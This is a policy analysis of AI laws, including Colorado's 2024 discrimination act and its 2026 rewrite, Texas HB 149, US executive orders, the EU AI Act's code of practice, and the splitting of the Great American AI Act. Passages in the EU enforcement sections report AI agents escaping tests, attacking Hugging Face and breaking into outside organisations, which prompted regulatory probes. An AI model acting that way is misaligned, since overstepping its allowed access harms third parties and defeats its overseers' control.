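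If the state treats each of the 300 rejected Black applicants in the example as a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $6 million. With a 10 percent chance that the state sues and an 80 percent chance that it then wins, the employer's expected penalty is $480,000. A $250,000 compliance programme that cuts the state's chance of winning to 20 percent reduces the expected penalty to $120,000. The programme is worth buying because the $360,000 reduction exceeds its cost.

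Much of that saving comes from having the right documents, and it would be nearly as large if the software stayed biased. Suppose another $100,000 of testing would halve the bias. That would save the employer about $60,000 in expected state penalties, less than the testing would cost. But the presumption and the defence applied only to suits by the attorney general. Rejected applicants could still sue under older discrimination laws, where neither would help the employer. If those suits cost it an expected $200,000 a year, halving the bias would save another $100,000, and the testing would be worthwhile. Colorado's law therefore largely kept the incentive to do more than the standard requires, which safe harbours tend to weaken.

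The reporting rule could have discouraged testing, because a developer that never looks for discrimination has nothing to report. The defence for companies that find and fix their own violations reduced this problem. The law also excluded self-testing from its definition of discrimination, so a company couldn't break the law just by running a biased system to study it.

### Which spending it rewarded

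The law rewarded spending on bias tests, records, annual assessments and staff to hear appeals. Spending a billion dollars on alignment research or on protecting models from theft would not have helped a frontier developer qualify for the presumption. NIST's framework also covers safety, security and privacy, so a company that adopted it for the defence would have done some work on those risks too. But for a loan-scoring tool, that work has very little to do with catastrophic risk.

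An earlier version of the bill had a section on general-purpose models. BSA, a software trade association, asked legislators to remove it because it regulated a kind of technology instead of particular uses, and the final law has no such section. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor, told the Senate that the bill had started with a much broader range of technologies, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Colorado legislators thus narrowed a broader AI bill to focus on bias, whereas critics of other AI bills complain that legislators add rules on bias to them.

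### The civil rights case

People rejected by software often don't know that software was involved, so they can't easily sue. Colorado's law would have required companies to tell them and to look for bias before it hurt anyone. Consumer advocates said that AI was already discriminating in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance prices, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

A rule that bans only intentional discrimination would miss some of the most harmful cases. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost to measure how sick the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting this would have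 raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This bias could arise without anyone intending it, and an annual check could well have found it.

Some supporters thought the law was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun that its enforcement was weak, its small business exemption was too broad and its trade secret exemption was open to abuse. He still thought the law was as good as he could have hoped for. The attorney general's office also testified that the bill might have too few guardrails.

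### The case against

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it and that nobody had first worked out where existing law fell short. The complaint about speed was fair, since the Senate received the bill on 10 April and both houses had passed it by 8 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

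Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, argued that a law about AI alone ignores discrimination by people, and that it is not always possible to tell whether a biased result came from the training data, the person who approved the decision or something else. It wanted stronger civil rights laws that apply whether or not a computer is involved. The Colorado Technology Association objected that people could appeal any decision they disliked, because they would not know whether discrimination had caused it.

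Cost is the strongest objection, because every deployer pays whether or not its system is biased. If 1,000 employers each spent $250,000 on compliance and 50 of them had biased software, they would spend a total of $5 million for each biased system the law could correct. That is a good reason to put more of the duty on developers, who can test a product once for all their customers. The case for relying on existing law instead is weaker, because a rejected applicant can already sue but gets little help finding out whether she has a case.

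The industry was divided over the law. Workday, which sells human resources software, welcomed it as a critical first step. Scherer said the bill basically originated in model legislation written by an HR technology company. Workday said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. A large vendor that already tests its products may benefit from a rule that its smaller rivals find expensive.

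### How the law came apart

Polis signed the bill "with reservations". He wrote that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent", and he encouraged legislators to reexamine that approach, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). He understated the reach of existing law. The Supreme Court recognised employment discrimination claims over unintended impact in 1971, and Congress wrote them into statute in 1991.

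He also worried about a patchwork of state rules. Rodriguez had drafted his bill alongside an identical one in Connecticut, but Connecticut's governor threatened a veto shortly before the final votes in Colorado, which left Colorado to go first and alone.

In December 2024 the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce tried to narrow the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination. Their *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024) would have replaced "unlawful differential treatment or impact" with a violation of existing state or federal discrimination law. Since the original already said "unlawful", the change might have made little difference in court, but it would have reassured companies that the law created no new kind of discrimination.

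Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. In a special session that August, legislators considered a bill to repeal the law and declare that ordinary discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI. They instead delayed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

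xAI then challenged the law in federal court. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

The replacement came from a task force convened by Polis that included technology companies and other businesses. He signed it on 14 May 2026. ArcaMax called it a significant rewrite and weakening of the original, but noted that Colorado would still be one of the few states with a law on discriminatory uses of AI.

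### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) and the repeal of the 2024 law both take effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 law's duties appear to have been in force on paper since 30 June 2026.

The new law drops the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It also drops the presumption and the defence, and complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law. Companies in Colorado will therefore get no legal reward for following a risk framework.

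Developers must still describe their systems' training data, known limits and proper uses to deployers. Deployers must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision. They must also explain the software's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider it, as far as that is "commercially reasonable".

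The section on liability creates a more promising incentive. It allows both developers and deployers to be held liable under state discrimination law, divides responsibility according to fault, and voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other party. If a court awards $1 million and finds the developer 60 percent at fault, the developer owes $600,000 and cannot use a contract to make the deployer pay it. That gives the developer a reason to test for bias even without a government checklist. But a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, and someone still has to discover and prove the discrimination.

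Enforcement looks weak. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that breaks the law through carelessness can therefore usually avoid a lawsuit by fixing the violation after the attorney general notifies it.

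Companies may also decide that their software does not "materially influence" decisions, and so the law doesn't cover them. New York City has had this problem with a 2023 rule that requires bias audits of hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The rule let employers judge whether their software played a large enough part in hiring to be covered, so the researchers could not tell which of the other employers were breaking it. Colorado's attorney general can reduce this problem by issuing rules with clear examples of what the law covers.

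### The Texas law

In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed a bill similar to Colorado's law. It would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to complete impact assessments. Business groups and free-market organisations attacked it as a burden that would drive AI investment out of the state. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, saying that it would hurt jobs and investment and that existing law protected consumers from discrimination.

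By then Capriglione had filed a much narrower bill, House Bill 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law dropped the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and limited the duty to tell people about AI mainly to government agencies and health care providers.

The law bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Unequal impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The employer in the earlier example would not break the law just because its software passed Black applicants at two-thirds of the rate for white applicants, and a company would not break it just by selling software like the kind Obermeyer studied. The law also bans systems designed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

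Texas adopted a version of Colorado's reward. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through outside feedback, through its own testing or by following state guidelines. It can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Unlike Colorado's defence, this one doesn't require the company to fix the violation, but the Texas attorney general must separately give companies 60 days to do so. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

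| | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | Texas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended discrimination | Duty to take reasonable care against it | Left to existing discrimination law | Not a violation by itself |
| Impact assessments | Required of larger deployers | Not required | Not required |
| Reward for following a risk framework | Defence, if the company also finds and fixes the violation | None | Defence, if an internal review finds the violation |
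| Time to fix a violation before a suit | None guaranteed | Usually 60 days, until 2030 | 60 days |
| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No |

The Texas defence is generous but worth little to most companies, because a company that does not intend to discriminate has almost no liability under the law. If a $250,000 risk programme removed a 1 percent chance of a $200,000 penalty, it would save the company $2,000 on average. The programme might help show that the company did not intend to discriminate, but a company can make that argument without one. Colorado's 2024 law could raise spending because it combined a defence with a duty that companies might break through carelessness.

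### The federal orders

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that, among other things, changes how AI models represent race or sex and builds in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the order's principles, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts.

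This order is mainly about political slant in a model's answers, while Colorado's law was about who gets a job or a loan. It does not stop a company from testing hiring software for unequal results. But a developer selling one model to both federal agencies and employers might worry that an adjustment made to reduce bias for employers would look like ideology to the agencies. The order also rewards documentation, because vendors can show neutrality partly by disclosing a model's instructions and evaluations.

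The December 2025 order that set up the task force to challenge state AI laws criticised Colorado's law, saying that its ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order told the Commerce Department to list state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deception overrides those laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

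The concern about false results has some basis, because if a lender's software correctly predicts that one group will default more often than another, the lender can equalise approval rates only by changing the scores or using different cutoffs. But Colorado's 2024 law did not require equal approval rates. It covered only unlawful impact, and existing law generally lets a business use an accurate test it needs, unless a less discriminatory one would work as well. In Obermeyer's example, removing the bias made the software better at finding the sickest patients.

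Trump had also told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about unintended impact. That strengthens the argument for state laws on the subject, because people harmed in this way can expect less help from the federal government.

The orders added to existing pressure on Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's campaign against state AI laws among the concerns behind the 2026 rewrite. But Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the original act, and legislators had delayed it once before the December order. The new law drops the term "algorithmic discrimination", though people can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination law.

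## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both bias, the subject of Colorado's law, and catastrophic risk, the subject of California's. It also covers the safety of AI in lifts, toys and medical devices. Legislators added the duties on the most capable models late in the negotiations and put them in a separate chapter, with their own fines and a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply.

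### How one law came to cover both

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law. Before selling a "high-risk" system, a company would have to manage its risks, test it, document it and declare that it met the requirements. High-risk systems were either AI in products that already had safety rules or AI for listed uses that can affect people's rights, such as hiring, lending and policing. The original proposal therefore covered fundamental rights, but it left out general-purpose models because it regulated AI by intended use and these models have no single intended use.

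The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position would have required general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses to meet a version of the high-risk requirements, with details to follow. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed that every developer of a "foundation model" reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It also called for wider bans on facial recognition and a duty on organisations using high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights.

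That autumn the negotiators discussed stricter duties for only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Two developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules.

Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament kept binding duties and fines, while the governments got broad wording, a high threshold for the strictest duties, and a code of practice to supply the detail. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have four more duties. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in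 the American laws, since it includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that three models exceed California's threshold and about 15 more exceed only the EU's. By those estimates, the European rule covers about six times as many models.

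### Which duties cost money

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act describes each duty in a sentence or two. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025.

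| Duty | What the developer pays for | What limits the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Test design, computing power, staff to attack the model | The developer chooses most of the tests |
| Risk reduction | Filters, refusal training, limits on access | The developer sets its own level of acceptable risk |
| Security | Protection of the weights and the buildings that hold them | The code's goal covers criminals and insiders, not necessarily hostile states |
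| Incident reporting | Monitoring, investigation, reports | Only serious incidents count |
| Outside evaluation (code only) | Fees, and access for the evaluators | Two exceptions |

The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the drafters removed it from the compulsory list over the objections of civil rights groups. Signatories must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. The chapter is therefore narrower than the Act, and a developer can't satisfy it by spending its whole budget on bias tests.

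The code also has the closest thing in European law to a spending floor. Signatories must give the people responsible for managing systemic risk enough staff, money and computing power for the task, and must give their evaluation teams enough time and compute. The code sets no percentage, so a developer could comply by using 6 percent of its research compute for safety, or 2 percent, unless the regulator shows that the amount is too small for the risk. This avoids having to define a research budget, but "enough" will be much harder for a regulator to enforce than a number.

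Outside evaluation was the most disputed duty. CSIS notes that the Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, while the code requires independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts. Industry complained, correctly, that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who led the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". He was right that companies have an incentive to judge their own models leniently. The exception for developers that cannot find qualified experts is a worry, because a developer that offers low fees or poor access may well find nobody willing to do the work.

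Incident reporting is stricter than under the American disclosure laws in one important way, because an incident can be reportable even if nobody dies or is injured. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to be reported within five days, if the Act applies to it.

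### What a signatory gets

Signing the code of practice gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have endorsed the code for that purpose. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must work out its own way of showing that it meets them.

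The code is not a safe harbour, because it does not protect signatories from lawsuits by victims and the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law. A second benefit comes from Article 101 of the Act, which requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but gives no formula for doing so. A company should expect a lower fine if it kept its commitments, but might not get one if it ignored them.

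Suppose a developer faces a 5 percent chance of a €300 million fine, an expected cost of €15 million. If it doesn't sign the code, it spends €10 million on its own proof of compliance, for a total of €25 million. If it signs, it spends €4 million on proof and €8 million on outside evaluators, for a total of €27 million, so it would rather not sign. It would sign if it expected its commitments to reduce the fine by more than about 13 percent. A vague promise of leniency can therefore matter, at least when the code costs only a little more than the alternative. Good outside testing might also make a fine less likely, which this example leaves out.

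### The maximum fine

The fine for breaking the general-purpose rules can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €50 billion of turnover:

3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

That is 100 times the €15 million alternative, which applies only to companies with less than €500 million of turnover. It is also more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

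A developer that dropped a required €50 million testing programme could expect to save money only if the chance of a maximum fine were below about 3.3 percent. But the Commission must make the fine proportionate. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, or €150 million, the developer could expect to save money unless the chance of the fine were above 33 percent. The size of the cap matters much less for deterrence than the chance that the regulator finds the violation and acts on it.

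The cap also depends on turnover in the financial year before the decision, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's sales rose from €10 billion to €50 billion in one year, the Commission could fine it no more than €300 million during that year.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which could cost a large developer more than a fine.

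### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the big Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not signed.

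xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that the Act and the code promote AI safety in part, but that other parts are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules are "clearly over-reach". It must now show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

If the code had been a single document, xAI would have had to accept copyright terms it disliked or reject safety terms it found acceptable, and its statement suggests it would have rejected the whole code. The separate chapters therefore probably led one more frontier developer to sign up to the safety terms. xAI still has its legal duties on the other two subjects. The separate chapters also spared smaller companies from the safety terms, which concern only the few companies that build the most advanced models.

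The only evidence that letting developers sign the chapters separately has an effect is one company's choice. Most signatories accepted all three chapters, and Meta turned them all down. Separate signing could also allow a frontier developer to sign the chapters on paperwork and refuse the one on safety.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The Commission had wanted to link the delay to the readiness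 of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, so companies know when they must comply.

The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule, so frontier developers gained no extra time. These rules are in their own chapter and don't depend on the late standards or on 27 national authorities, so legislators could delay the rest of the Act without changing them. The delay fell mostly on the parts that deal with product safety and discrimination. A company that sells biased hiring software in Europe, for example, gained 16 months.

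The amending law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. In January the Commission had opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after such images made with xAI's Grok appeared on the platform, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

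The ban itself requires some safety spending. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a general-purpose image tool violates the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the banned material without significant technical changes. The law's recitals list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A developer that relies only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

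The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The developer with €50 billion of turnover could therefore be fined €3.5 billion, more than twice the maximum for failing to assess whether its model could help build a biological weapon. The higher rate applies to all the Act's banned practices, so legislators did not set out to rank these two harms. But a compliance department that sets priorities by the size of the fines would put the image filter first.

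### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, which has few staff to do so. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes a new enforcement team of 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a European policy group, has recommended having at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030.

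The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

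The AI Office soon focused mainly on the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It sent more questions on 6 November. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

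The results for incident reporting are mixed. The Commission received reports, whereas California said the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold. But a regulator that learns of incidents from the press can't rely on companies to report everything, and companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

Virkkunen also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. It is effectively an obligation for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both signed the code. Meta, which did not sign it, could reply that the Act allows internal evaluation.

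On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose AI.

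### Whether the Act covers a test

Companies have a serious legal argument against these cases, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the escapes happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said that the rules do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

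The Act's text gives some support to each side. The duty to assess systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development, and that wording would have little effect if the Act did not apply to anything before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the Act uses that phrase for planned trials and these events were unplanned. The Commission's position is weaker for a model that its developer never releases in Europe.

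The answer affects how much developers spend on containing their models. On the official's reading, a developer faces no fine for a careless test unless the model escapes. Suppose a developer with €50 billion of turnover runs tests with a 2 percent chance of an escape that would bring the maximum fine. Its expected fine is €30 million. Halving the risk would save it €15 million, so it would spend €10 million on extra containment to do so, but not €20 million. If the fine were €150 million, which is more likely, halving the risk would save only €1.5 million. If the rules applied to the test itself, the AI Office could order better containment before an escape. Legislators could settle the question by limiting how far the exemption covers models that a developer already considers dangerous.

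### Whether companies changed what they do

There is little evidence yet that the Act has raised safety spending. The leading developers had safety frameworks before the code existed, and CSIS cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that found a great deal of overlap between the frameworks and the code. As with SB 53, the Act should therefore matter most for developers that have done less on safety.

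xAI may be one of them. It published a fuller risk management framework in August 2025, three weeks after saying it would sign the safety chapter. But it had promised to publish a framework at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, so the code may have had nothing to do with it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the incidents. If the Commission publishes their answers, they could be the best evidence so far of the Act's effect, though the Act was only one of several pressures on the two companies. Uuk also describes an open letter from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build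 the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

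## Why AI safety bills take in other subjects

Scope expansion means adding subjects to a bill beyond the problem it was first meant to address. It matters for safety spending because companies and regulators must divide their money among more subjects, and each new subject can win or lose votes the bill needs. The EU passed a single law covering bias, product safety and catastrophic risk. Two members of Congress drafted a similarly broad bill in 2026 but broke it up within two months.

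### How bills grow

Sponsors often add a subject to win votes. Suppose a safety bill has 46 of the 51 votes it needs. Adding public computing for universities might gain six votes and lose none, enough to pass the bill, while adding bias rules might gain eight but lose five, leaving it two votes short. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried adding subjects after the Senate rejected a plain moratorium on state AI laws. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that her bill combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech.

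Advocates also disagree about what "safety" means. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the real dangers were harms existing systems already cause, such as the exploitation of workers. People who hold that view see bias rules as part of safety and consider a bill without them incomplete.

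Broad wording can bring new subjects into a bill without any amendment. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, such incidents could include loss of control, as well as a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. Officials could therefore spend much of the testing budget on studying wages.

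Most bills never get a vote, so legislators attach their ideas to the few that will. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes Republican plans to add preemption of state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills, after two failed attempts to attach it to unrelated legislation. One of those attempts used the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025)). A year later, members of both parties wanted to use the next defence bill to restrict chip exports to China.

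Opponents may also help add a provision to sink a bill. In 1956 Representative Adam Clayton Powell sincerely proposed denying federal school-building money to segregated schools. Many Republicans voted for his amendment and then against the amended bill, which failed. The tactic doesn't always work. Howard Smith, who opposed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, added sex to its ban on employment discrimination, and Congress passed the act anyway. Historians still argue over his motives. None of the AI bills discussed here is a clear example of this tactic, though motives are hard to prove.

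### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its four parts covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

Much of the draft Great American AI Act had little to do with dangerous models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that employers would have had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff if AI was a substantial factor. The Commerce Department would have studied how federal agencies pressure AI companies over content. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft also included grants for maintainers of open-source software and new federal survey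 questions about AI use.

The sponsors left out copyright, child safety and bias, which is why Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls the draft "a grab bag, not an omnibus". He says that another House package already dealt with children, and that bias had become unacceptable to Republicans as a subject. Trahan told Hendrix that she wanted to focus on catastrophic risk and near-term effects on workers.

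The extra subjects did not win over the draft's critics. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the education and workforce provisions but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, said the draft could not serve as "the basis for productive dialogue". And 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The main disputes were over the rules for developers and the power of the states, so a shorter bill with the same preemption clause would probably have met much the same opposition.

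The draft's breadth caused a different problem. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If each committee had an independent 80 percent chance of approving its part in time, the chance of all of them doing so would be 17 percent with eight committees and 64 percent with two. Real committees influence each other, and House leaders can bypass them, but each additional committee is another place where a bill can stall.

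A single committee for AI would reduce this problem, but existing committees resist losing power. Obernolte told Axios (2025) that some had objected to his proposal for a select committee because they feared losing jurisdiction. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against the same idea after Democrats won both houses in November 2026.

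Obernolte and Trahan therefore divided the draft. They put most of the material on research, education and standards into eleven bills that went to the House Science Committee, and they put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act. House leaders referred the FRONTIER Act to only two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Several of the 11 bills were older than the draft. In September 2024, the same committee had approved bills with the same names as four of the 11 (Axios (2024)), including one to create a national computing resource for AI researchers. Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu had also combined earlier bipartisan proposals into a package in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026). Legislators later separated the bills, but by that September they were considering combining them again. Obernolte told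 Saxena that the pieces could form one bill for a floor vote in December.

### What the split gained and cost

Splitting the draft into separate bills got most of it through committee quickly. The Science Committee approved ten bills on 25 June, and an eleventh, on technical standards, seems to have followed in July. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that most of the June votes were unanimous. Members could also vote against one part without blocking the rest. One Republican opposed the bill on AI education in schools, and another opposed the bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use.

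The sponsors could also rewrite the safety rules without reopening everything else. Representative Scott Peters said that advice from researchers and civil society had turned the draft into "a targeted bill" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, once called the AI Safety Institute, may get less money. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, a total of $300 million. The separate bill authorises $20 million a year for six years, a total of $120 million. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed restoring the $100 million a year, then withdrew his amendment. The split may not have caused the cut, since the draft also made the centre responsible for licensing auditors. The committee's chairman supports a higher figure,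 and $20 million is at least twice what Congress provided for 2026.

Smaller bills still attracted additions. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists 22 amendments to the ten bills, apart from full replacement texts. The committee adopted 11 and voted down two, and members withdrew the other nine. Representative Luz Rivas said that the Republican majority had threatened to pull the data centre bill if she offered an amendment on the effects on nearby communities. That kept the bill narrow, but it also prevented a vote on a reasonable question. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Representative Zoe Lofgren's office complains that Republicans also blocked proposals on young people's exposure to AI and on community colleges.

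The worst effect of using separate bills is that the safety rules fell behind. By mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing. In a single package, popular research grants might have helped the safety rules pass. With separate bills, legislators can vote for the grants and say they have acted on AI without regulating developers.

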